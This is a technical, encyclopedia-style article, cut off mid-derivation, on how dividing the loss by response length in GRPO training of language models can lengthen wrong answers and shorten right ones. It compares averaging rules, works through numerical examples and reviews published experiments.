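# Length bias in token-normalised policy-gradient training of language models

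## How a model is trained on right and wrong answers, and where length enters the loss

Length bias, in the training of language models by reinforcement learning, is a preference for some answer lengths that comes from the loss function and not from the reward. In the best-known case, the training program adds up the loss over every token of an answer and divides by the number of tokens. This gives each token in a longer answer less weight, and critics argue that it teaches models to write longer wrong answers. The division is part of the original form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024 and that many groups have since used to train models on mathematics and code.

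### Tokens, completions and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a token limit. The full answer, including any reasoning text, is called a completion or a response.

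In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the model, and each action is one token. We write $q$ for the question, $o$ for the completion, $o_t$ for its $t$-th token, $|o|$ for its length in tokens and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of the $t$-th token is $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$, where $o_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole completion is the product of these probabilities over all its tokens.

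A program checks the final answer and assigns the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave a completion 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek applied the same rule to the 26,000 mathematics questions described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes this kind of binary reward as common practice, and its checker looks for an exact match in a marked span at the end of the completion. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a less common variant that scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0.

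Such a reward applies to the completion as a whole, with no credit for a good intermediate step and no penalty for a long route to the answer. Length affects the reward directly only at the token limit, because most set-ups count a completion as wrong if it is truncated (cut off by the limit). So if training shifts a model towards longer or shorter completions, either the new length helps it get answers right or the shift comes from the loss.

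### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(q,o)]$. The checker is a fixed program with no slope to follow, so the gradient has to come through the probabilities of the completions. The standard step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that a program can estimate from samples. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the completion's log-probability splits into one term per token:

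$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\big(R(q,o) - B\big)\right]$$

$B$ is a baseline, and $R - B$ is the advantage. Training samples a completion, then raises the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Liu and colleagues derive this from the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. The gradients of their logs therefore average to zero, and so does their product with any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token. The baseline does change what a single sample contributes. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a wrong answer would contribute nothing. Subtracting an average reward gives wrong answers a negative advantage, so training lowers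 the probability of their tokens. The question of whether long wrong answers are penalised less arises only because of this subtraction.

The sum in the formula has no divisor. A completion of 400 tokens contributes four times as many terms as one of 100 tokens, and every term is multiplied by the full advantage.

### The GRPO objective

GRPO is based on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so it helps to take several update steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, however, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO measures this drift by dividing a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It then limits how much the objective can gain from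 moving this ratio away from 1.

The limit is called clipping. With the usual setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the token still contributes, and the gradient pushes its probability back. In the robot tasks of Schulman and colleagues, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The same objective with no clipping or other restraint averaged −0.39.

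PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to supply a baseline for each token. For language models that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, removed it. For each question the program samples a group of $G$ completions, 64 in that paper, and uses the mean reward of the group as the baseline for all of them. The objective, which training maximises (the loss is its negative), is

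$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \big(\ell_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big)\right]$$

with

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

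The index $i$ runs over the $G$ completions in the group, and $t$ runs over the tokens of each. Completion $o_i$ has reward $R_i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The probability ratio for the $t$-th token is $r_{i,t}$, where $s_{i,t}$ is the question plus all the tokens before that one, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the completions. Every token of a completion receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from a fixed reference model. Both Liu and colleagues and *DAPO* leave it out when a checker supplies the reward, and the formulas below omit it too.

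If 4 of the 16 completions in a group are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right completion then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the rarer outcome has the larger advantage in absolute value. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, because it doubles both the rewards' differences from the mean and the standard deviation. If all 16 completions are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The *DAPO* recipe discards such groups and samples others in their place.

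Liu and colleagues object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. But the division scales every advantage in a group by the same number, so it cannot favour a long completion over a short one for the same question. Subtracting the mean cannot do so either. Including a completion's own reward in the mean only multiplies its advantage by $(G-1)/G$, compared with using the mean reward of the other completions.

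The remaining factor is $1/|o_i|$. *DeepSeekMath* describes a run with a single update per batch of samples. Every ratio then equals 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect, and the GRPO gradient differs from the policy gradient in two ways. GRPO rescales the advantages within each group by a common factor, and it divides each completion's sum by that completion's length, which has no counterpart in the policy gradient.

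### Three averaging rules

The clipped term $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of one token. A training program adds up these contributions and divides the total to get a single number. Three divisors are in common use.

Per-response averaging takes the mean within each completion and then the mean over completions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

Pooled-token averaging adds up all the tokens in the group, or in the whole batch, and divides by how many there are:

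$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i |o_i|}$$

A constant divisor replaces the length with a number $C$ that stays fixed for the whole run:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{C}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

Liu and colleagues use the constant divisor in Dr. GRPO, their corrected version of the algorithm, and suggest setting $C$ to the token limit.

Suppose a group consists of two completions, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, and let $C = 1000$. Per-response averaging gives each token in the short completion a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{100} = \tfrac{1}{200}$ and each token in the long one $\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{400} = \tfrac{1}{800}$. Pooled-token averaging gives each of the 500 tokens a weight of $\tfrac{1}{500}$. The constant divisor gives each token a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{1000} = \tfrac{1}{2000}$.

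| Averaging rule | Each token, 100-token completion | Each token, 400-token completion | Whole completion, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response | 1/200 | 1/800 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Pooled-token | 1/500 | 1/500 | 1/5 and 4/5 |
| Constant divisor (1000) | 1/2000 | 1/2000 | 1/20 and 1/5 |

The ratio between token weights matters more than their absolute size, because scaling every token's weight equally mostly acts as a change in step size. Per-response averaging gives every completion the same total weight, so a token in the short completion counts four times as much as a token in the long one. If both completions are wrong, each token in the long one gets a quarter of the downward push that a token in the short one gets. The claim that the division favours long wrong answers is based on this difference.

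Pooled-token averaging and the constant divisor both weight all tokens in the group equally, but only the pooled weight depends on the completions' lengths. If the longer completion grew from 400 tokens to 900, the pooled weight would fall from 1/500 to 1/1000 for every token in the group, including those of the short completion. The constant-divisor weight would stay at 1/2000.

The names for these averaging rules vary. Code libraries call per-response averaging seq-mean-token-mean and pooled-token averaging token-mean, and *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both under those names. *DAPO* calls them sample-level and token-level. The name GRPO is also ambiguous, so a statement that a model "was trained with GRPO" does not establish which average was used. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems, writes GRPO with the original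 $1/|o_i|$, whereas the overview table in *ARLArena* uses the plain name GRPO for the pooled-token formula and lists the original rule as a variant with a subscript.

The term "token-normalised" is ambiguous because it covers both per-response and pooled-token averaging, which each divide by a count of sampled tokens. The length bias discussed here comes from per-response averaging, which can give two tokens with the same advantage different weights because one is in a longer answer.

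### Where the division came from

Open-source PPO code normalised the loss by response length before DeepSeek published GRPO. Liu and colleagues inspected five codebases (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found this normalisation in all of them, although they write the PPO objective as a plain sum over tokens. Their table labels each codebase biased but does not show whether the code averaged within each response or over pooled tokens.

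They speculate that programmers carried over the habit of dividing the loss by length from pretraining. In pretraining, a program packs text into contexts of one fixed length and averages the loss over each context, which helps numerical stability. This is harmless because the divisor is always the same. In reinforcement learning, completions vary in length, so the same line of code divides by a different number for each of them.

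The published formulas give no reason to doubt this, though they suggest the habit was already in the mathematics as well as the code.

*DeepSeekMath* states the PPO objective with a $1/|o|$ in front of the sum, and puts the same factor into a general gradient formula meant to cover supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO. So whether "the PPO objective" includes this division depends on which statement of it one reads. In the original, Schulman and colleagues also average over timesteps, but in their algorithm each of $N$ parallel actors contributes a segment of exactly $T$ timesteps, so the divisor $NT$ is constant. When each segment is a completion that ends wherever the model ends it, the divisor varies with the completion's length.

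### The growing responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The choice of divisor, which had looked like an implementation detail, drew more interest after DeepSeek published the training curves of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it made by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained base model, without first training it to imitate human-written solutions. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response length on the training questions also rose steadily.

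*DeepSeek-R1* presents the second curve as an increase in "thinking time" that arose from the model's own adaptation. As evidence that the added text was useful, it cites more frequent reflection, more exploration of alternative solutions, and a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" at one stage of training. Many readers also took the curve to show reasoning emerging.

Two details in the same paper complicate that reading. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so at least part of the growth followed a change the trainers made. The paper's GRPO objective also has one probability ratio for each whole completion and no $1/|o_i|$. Taken literally, that formula does not divide by length, because the gradient of a completion's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. But the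 paper cites the original GRPO work for its algorithm, and the formula in that work explicitly divides by length. The published formulas therefore don't show which average DeepSeek's code computed.

Other groups soon reproduced the growth in length, some of them with PPO instead of GRPO. The length division in GRPO's loss could still be partly responsible, because Liu and colleagues found the same division in five codebases, including those of two of the PPO projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They argued that this bias might have contributed to R1-Zero's responses growing longer, without denying that the model had become better at mathematics. DeepSeek's curve doesn't show whether the bias contributed, because it plots a single average over right and wrong responses.

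## Why dividing by length penalises long wrong answers less

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length gives larger updates to shorter right answers, which have a positive advantage, and smaller penalties to longer wrong ones. Training therefore favours brevity when the answer is right and length when it is wrong. Later papers make much the same argument. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, lists the smaller per-token penalty on long wrong responses among the distortions of GRPO.

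Dividing by length still penalises long wrong answers, so the smaller penalty leads a model to write longer ones only if several conditions hold. The update has to behave as though it were maximising advantage divided by length. Wrong completions for the same prompt have to differ in length. Reducing the probability of one wrong completion less than another's has to increase its share of the wrong answers. The effect also has to carry over to text the model hasn't produced before. Most of these conditions follow from arithmetic, but the last is an empirical question.

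### Advantage divided by length

Consider again a single update on fresh samples, where every probability ratio is 1. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, simplify the GRPO objective for cases like this. They drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model, assume that every ratio lies inside the clipping range, and move the advantage out of the sum over tokens. Each completion's sum then has the factor $\hat{A}_i/|o_i|$ in front of it. At a ratio of 1, the gradient of the ratio equals the gradient of the token's log-probability, so the token terms add up to the gradient of the whole completion's log-probability:

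$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\right]$$

The ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with $\hat{A}_i$ in place of the quotient. So per-response averaging takes the step that policy-gradient training would take if the reward for a completion were its advantage divided by its length (the implied reward).

Let $p$ be the share of right answers in the group. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, which scales every answer in the group equally, a right answer of length $L$ has an implied reward of $(1-p)/L$ and a wrong one has $-p/L$. With $p = 0.5$, a wrong answer's implied reward is −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.00125 at 400.

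"Reward" is a loose word for this. The implied reward of a wrong answer is negative at every length, so long wrong answers are still penalised. The advantage also depends on how the rest of the group did, so a completion's implied reward changes as the policy changes. It describes the direction of one training step, not a fixed goal for the whole run.

Splitting the implied reward in two shows where the preference for long wrong answers comes from:

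$$\frac{R-p}{L} = \frac{R}{L} - \frac{p}{L}$$

For a wrong answer, $R$ is 0, so only the baseline part, $p/L$, remains. A baseline averages out only if it doesn't depend on the chosen tokens, but $p/L$ does, since every choice between stopping and going on affects $L$. It therefore pushes the policy towards long completions, where $1/L$ is small. For right answers, the $R/L$ part outweighs this push, so the net effect favours short completions. Subtracting a baseline produces a preference for length only when combined with the division.

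### What happens to the mix of wrong answers

Wrong completions for one prompt vary in length. Some stop soon after a slip, while others are what Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, call dead ends, which often take the form of endless repetition. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11,519 tokens for wrong answers and 3,518 for right ones. These averages cover many questions and don't measure the spread within one group, but an answer that stops after a slip is unlikely to be as long as one that loops. If every wrong completion ran to the token limit, they would all be equally long, and dividing by length could not favour any of them.

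A small example with invented numbers shows how the implied reward changes such a mix. Suppose a model gives one of four completions to a prompt, each with probability 25%. The completions are a right and a wrong answer of 100 tokens, and a right and a wrong answer of 400 tokens. Right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong answers −0.5. Each completion has its own adjustable score, which training changes in proportion to the implied reward. This multiplies each completion's probability by $\exp(100 \times \text{implied reward})$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor of 100 represents the amount of training; a smaller factor would give the same pattern with smaller shifts.

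| Completion | Implied reward | Before | After, per-response averaging | After, constant divisor of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.005 | 25% | 38.6% | 29.9% |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.00125 | 25% | 26.5% | 29.9% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.005 | 25% | 14.2% | 20.1% |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.00125 | 25% | 20.7% | 20.1% |

Under per-response averaging, both wrong answers become less likely, but the short one loses more probability. The long one's share of the wrong answers therefore rises from one half to 59%, and the mean length of a wrong answer rises from 250 to about 278 tokens. With a constant divisor of 250, both have an implied reward of −0.002 and lose the same amount of probability, so the mean length stays at 250 tokens.

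So the claim that training "encourages" long wrong answers is usually about relative frequency, but it can also be true in absolute terms. Suppose 20% of the completions for a harder prompt are right and 400 tokens long, 60% are wrong and 100 tokens long, and 20% are wrong and 400 tokens long. The advantages are +0.8 for right answers and −0.2 for wrong ones, so the implied rewards for the three groups are +0.002, −0.002 and −0.0005. The same calculation moves the long wrong answer from 20% to 20.6%. Its implied reward is negative, but the short wrong answer loses so much probability that the long one gains some of it. A constant divisor of 250 would reduce the long wrong answer to 18.2%. Under any constant divisor, all wrong answers for a prompt have the same negative implied reward and the average over the prompt is zero, so in this model every wrong answer loses probability.

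Right answers, by contrast, become shorter on average. In the table, the short right answer gains the most of the four, and the mean length of a right answer falls from 250 tokens to about 222. Fatemi and colleagues prove a related result about the first tokens of two right completions that have the same advantage but different lengths. If the two tokens start out equally likely, the one that leads to the shorter completion generally receives the larger gradient, because dividing by length shrinks the other's gradient more. The exact condition contains a factor that depends on the network, but they judge from their experiments that it matters little. Clipping can also end this preference for the shorter completion.

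*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts this account but doubts that the effect is large in GRPO, on the grounds that the gradients from right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single step. It expects more trouble in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for each whole completion, where right answers can dominate the update. Balanced gradients limit the effect on the average length of all answers, which depends on the mix of right and wrong ones, but wrong answers can still get longer while right ones get shorter. This happens in the table's example, even though the four implied rewards sum to exactly zero.

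### The decision to stop

A real model determines a completion's length by choosing, at every position, between the end token and some other token. It has no separate score for each completion. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes length as controlled by the end token's probability at each position, so raising the probability of another token where the model might have stopped makes stopping less likely.

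Per-response averaging divides the advantage by the completion's length. If a wrong completion has an advantage of −0.5, the update lowers the log-probability of its end token with a weight of 0.005 when it stops at token 100, and 0.00125 when it stops at token 400. Training therefore discourages ending a wrong answer at token 100 four times as strongly as ending one at token 400.

When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of any token in the completion reduces the loss. Fatemi and colleagues prove this for the end token and conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses. Their argument leaves out the other tokens. A wrong completion of 400 tokens also contains 399 choices to continue, and training discourages those as well. Their theorem also holds for any positive divisor, so it doesn't establish what dividing by length contributes.

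To see the net effect, one has to average over all the completions that reach a given position. Suppose the model has an independent score for ending at that point in the text. Writing $\tilde{R}$ for the implied reward, the expected push on that score is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid \text{end here}] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid \text{continue}].$$

If an attempt has gone wrong beyond repair at token 100, the model can end there, with an implied reward of −0.005, or continue to token 400, with an implied reward of −0.00125. The reward for ending is lower by 0.00375, so training makes ending at token 100 less likely. With a constant divisor of 250, both options have an implied reward of −0.002, so training discourages them equally. In this case, all the pressure to keep writing comes from dividing by length.

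Usually the text so far doesn't settle whether the answer will be right. Suppose the chance of a right answer is $c$ whether the model stops at position $t$ or at a later position $t'$. The difference is then

$$(c-p)\left(\frac{1}{t}-\frac{1}{t'}\right).$$

Training makes stopping less likely when the attempt is going worse than usual for this question ($c < p$) and more likely when it is going better than usual. If nothing in the text distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one, $c$ equals $p$ and training does not push the probability of stopping either way. So wrong answers can lengthen while right answers shorten only if the text contains some sign of how the attempt is going, such as a failed check or an expression that does not simplify, and the network responds to it.

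The bias can work against useful reasoning. Let $p$ be 0.5, and suppose that stopping at token 100 gives a 60% chance of being right while continuing to token 400 gives 80%. Continuing earns a higher actual reward on average, but the implied reward averages 0.1/100 = 0.001 for stopping and 0.3/400 = 0.00075 for continuing, so per-response averaging pushes the model to stop early.

The reward can also change the length of answers without any effect from the divisor. Han and colleagues, whose own code weights all tokens in a group equally, add up the advantages of a group's tokens, counting each end token negatively. The total has the same sign as the mean length of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. They conclude that this form of GRPO amplifies any link between length and correctness already present in the samples. Their sum is a rough measure, because it assumes that every token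 influences length equally, but it illustrates why a change in length does not by itself indicate a length bias.

### The case for equal weight per completion

A long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one only when the loss is divided by each completion's own length, as in per-response averaging. Some practitioners regard this rule as neutral because it gives each completion the same total weight regardless of length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, takes this view, saying that long and short answers "pull equally" under per-response averaging. It mistakenly attributes the smaller per-token penalty to pooled-token averaging, and recommends switching to per-response averaging when responses grow while accuracy stays flat.

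The true policy gradient puts the full advantage on every token, so a 400-token completion has four times the total weight of a 100-token one with the same advantage. This still treats the two completions alike, because the token terms add up to a single quantity, the gradient of the completion's log-probability, and the true gradient multiplies that quantity by the advantage whatever the length. The longer completion has more total weight only because its sum has more terms. Dividing the advantage by length gives both completions the same total token weight, but it scales down the longer completion's gradient more.

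The true gradient does not penalise long wrong answers too much on average. A single update may lower a long completion's log-probability further, since it changes the probabilities of more tokens. But when training lowers the probability of a sampled token, it raises the probability of the alternatives at that position. If those alternatives lead to wrong answers just as often, other samples will push them back down. These changes cancel on average, as they did for the end token under a constant divisor, leaving only noise from the particular samples drawn. Under per-response averaging, they don't cancel even on average, so the error is a bias rather than noise.

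Fatemi and colleagues raise a different objection to Liu and colleagues, although they agree about the direction of the effect. They point out that as a response gets longer, the sum in the numerator grows as well as the length in the denominator. This is true of the objective's value. At a ratio of 1, every token contributes exactly the advantage, so the average over a completion is the advantage, whatever its length. But training follows the gradient, where $1/|o_i|$ multiplies the gradient of the completion's whole log-probability. More generally, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, advise against using the value of the loss to monitor training at all, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and what is left mostly reflects fluctuations in the probability ratios.

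In PPO even the value of the loss can depend on length. PPO typically shrinks the influence of the final reward by a factor $\lambda$, often 0.95, for each token of distance from the end. The last few dozen tokens then carry nearly all of it. The sum over the completion levels off at about $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ times the final term, while the divisor keeps growing. Fatemi and colleagues derive that the average loss is proportional to

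$$-\frac{R'}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus a bounded error, where $T$ is the length and $R'$ is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. For a given negative $R'$, a wrong answer of 400 tokens has a quarter of the loss of one of 100 tokens.

To test this, they used PPO to train the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every completion scored −0.5. GRPO would have learned nothing from these completions because they all scored the same. The policy loss fell as the responses grew, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives response length. The result fits the formula, but a correlation between loss and length within one run can't show that the division caused the growth.

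### Shared openings and the optimiser

Completions for the same prompt often begin with the same words. Until they diverge, each token belongs to several completions and receives the sum of their weights. A token in a long wrong answer therefore does not necessarily get a small penalty, because it may also appear at the start of a short right answer.

Fontana and colleagues calculate the total contribution to the update from tokens in an opening that a whole group of completions shares. If every completion has the same weight per token, the contributions cancel because the advantages sum to zero. This is sensible, since a shared opening can't explain why only some of the completions were right. With weights proportional to $1/|o_i|$, the contributions generally don't cancel. Suppose a right answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 400 tokens and an advantage of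 −0.5. Each token in the shared opening gets 0.005 − 0.00125 = +0.00375, so training reinforces the opening. If the right answer is the long one, each token gets −0.00375 and training discourages the opening, even though the model solved the problem half the time in both cases.

Fontana and colleagues say that this signal encourages short right answers and long wrong ones. Their argument seems to need a further step, because strengthening an opening that all the sampled completions share doesn't favour one completion over another. The preference for certain lengths has to come from the tokens after the completions diverge, including the end token. The signal on the shared tokens changes the probability of an opening for reasons unrelated to its quality, though it will have little effect on an opening that the model already produces almost every time.

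Another possible way to avoid this effect is through the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that, with AdamW, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the updates unchanged. This holds only if there is no penalty for drifting from a reference model and the small constant AdamW adds to the denominator for numerical stability is negligible. The constant defaults to $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, but some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which may be comparable to small gradients.

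If every completion doubled in length, halving all the implied rewards, AdamW would soon cancel the halving. But it can't cancel the four-to-one ratio between the token weights of a 100-token and a 400-token completion, because it receives a single gradient for the batch, in which the loss function has already weighted and combined the tokens.

Clipping may have somewhat more effect when training takes several steps on each batch. The tokens of short completions have the largest weights, so they should tend to reach the clipping limit first and stop contributing to the gradient, which would narrow the gap between short and long completions. But AdamW carries over part of its previous steps, and Fontana and colleagues show that this momentum moves the policy further past the limit after the clipped gradient has fallen to zero.

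### Length as a general habit

A sampled completion of several hundred tokens will almost never come up again word for word, so changing its probability matters little in itself. The change matters because the same parameters produce the text for every prompt. Lowering the end token's probability after one failed attempt may lower it after other failed attempts, and raising the probability of phrases that extend an answer may raise it in other answers. These effects depend on how the network generalises, and the loss function doesn't guarantee them.

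*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the argument implies that training only on wrong samples should lengthen a model's output and training only on right samples should shorten it. Samineni and colleagues ran a partial test of this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They measured answer lengths on puzzles the model hadn't trained on. Under GRPO, the mean length of wrong answers fell at first and then rose substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. A simpler method that raised the probability of right answers and lowered that of wrong ones showed the same pattern. When they trained only on right answers, wrong and right answers stayed at comparable lengths.

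The habit carried over to new puzzles, and it seems to have come from training on wrong answers. The run that used only right answers also produced fewer wrong answers over time, but without the same growth in length. This makes it less likely that wrong answers grew longer just because the model was solving more puzzles and the ones it still got wrong were harder. The comparison isn't perfect, because the run that used only right answers ended up solving 54% of puzzles, against 71% for GRPO.

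The experiment changed whether wrong answers counted at all, not how the loss averaged them. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to spreading the advantage evenly over the tokens, combined with scaling by length. Spreading the advantage evenly can't cause the growth on its own, because the true policy gradient for a reward on the final answer also gives every token the same advantage. Only the scaling by length differs from the true gradient.

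Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, varied the share of wrong answers in another way, by training separate models on easy and hard geometry questions. They judged difficulty by how often a model solved each question in eight attempts. The model trained on hard questions wrote much longer responses with only a marginal gain in accuracy, while the one trained on easy questions wrote shorter responses and became more accurate. They attribute this to the $1/|o_i|$ factor in the gradient, since hard questions produce more wrong answers. But hard questions may also need longer solutions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

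A gap between the lengths of wrong and right answers is even weaker evidence. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with per-response averaging. The argument predicts such a gap, but Fatemi and colleagues found one in every model they examined and describe it as common to models with and without reinforcement learning. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 1,107 tokens on wrong MATH500 answers and 529 on right ones.

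A closer test has to change the length divisor. Liu and colleagues changed both this divisor and the division by the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO, and found that wrong answers on benchmark questions were substantially shorter than with GRPO.

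## What the bias predicts for training curves

Dividing by length makes wrong answers longer and right answers shorter. The bias therefore predicts that the two lengths will move apart, but it doesn't in general predict whether their average will rise or fall. Most published training curves plot only that average, taken over right and wrong completions together.

### One small training step

When a small training step changes the log-probability of each completion, the mean length changes by the covariance between length and that change, so the mean rises if longer completions tend to gain probability at the expense of shorter ones. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *IAPO* while studying a method that gives more credit to informative tokens. They use it to compare the mean length after a step of their method with that after a step of GRPO, but the proof applies to any small change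 in the parameters.

The formulas below apply the same identity to the implied reward. They are a new derivation, not a published result, and they depend on several simplifications. Each completion for a prompt has its own score, so training on one completion affects the others only because the probabilities must sum to 1. The samples are fresh, so clipping has no effect. The group is large enough for its mean reward to equal the true chance of a right answer, $p$. Each step then changes a completion's log-probability by its implied reward minus the mean implied reward, times a small step size $\eta$:

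$$\Delta \log \pi(o) = \eta\,\big(\tilde{R}(o) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}]\big), \qquad \tilde{R}(o) = \frac{A(o)}{L(o)}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $L$ is the length. The formulas describe a natural policy gradient step, so they omit the completion's current probability, which would also scale each change in an ordinary gradient step on separate scores.

### Wrong and right answers move apart

Let every wrong answer have an advantage of $-a$. The wrong answers' shares relative to one another depend only on their own implied rewards, so the covariance runs over wrong answers alone. Since $L \times 1/L = 1$, it simplifies to

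$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_w[L] = \eta\,\text{Cov}_w\!\left(L, -\frac{a}{L}\right) = \eta\,a\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[L]\,\mathbb{E}_w[1/L] - 1\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the mean over wrong answers. By Jensen's inequality, the product of the mean length and the mean of $1/L$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all the lengths are the same. So the mean length of wrong answers never falls. For right answers with an advantage of $b$, the sign reverses:

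$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_r[L] = -\eta\,b\,\big(\mathbb{E}_r[L]\,\mathbb{E}_r[1/L] - 1\big)$$

In the earlier four-completion example, half the wrong answers have 100 tokens and half have 400. Their mean length is 250 and their mean $1/L$ is 0.00625, so the product is 1.5625. With $a = 0.5$ and the example's training factor of 100 as the step size, the formula predicts growth of about 28 tokens, which agrees with the rise from 250 to 278 in the full calculation.

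The speed of the drift depends on how widely the lengths vary relative to their mean. If the wrong answers had 240 and 260 tokens instead, the mean would still be 250, but the bracket would shrink from 0.5625 to 0.0016 and the drift would be about 350 times slower. The effect should therefore be large for prompts that produce both quick failures and endless loops, and almost absent when the failed attempts are all about the same length.

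Multiplying every length by ten leaves the bracket unchanged, so wrong answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens would also gain only 28 tokens. In practice AdamW would largely cancel the uniform fall in the implied rewards, so the growth would be closer to 280 tokens, the same proportion as before.

*R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths on the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the base model and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. The gap widened as predicted, but right answers did not get shorter. This is weak evidence either way, because the training was brief and there may be few wrong answers among 100 questions.

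The formulas also describe one prompt at a time, so the prediction is about wrong and right answers to the same prompts. A curve that pools many prompts can show the same separation in length without any bias. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one 100 times each, and its wrong answers are 200 tokens long on the easy question and 800 on the hard one. If it gets 50 easy attempts and 90 hard ones wrong, its wrong answers average 586 tokens. If training then reduces the easy failures to 10 and changes nothing else, the average rises to 740.

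### The average over all completions

Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages average zero. If we again ignore the division by the standard deviation, the change in the mean length of all completions is

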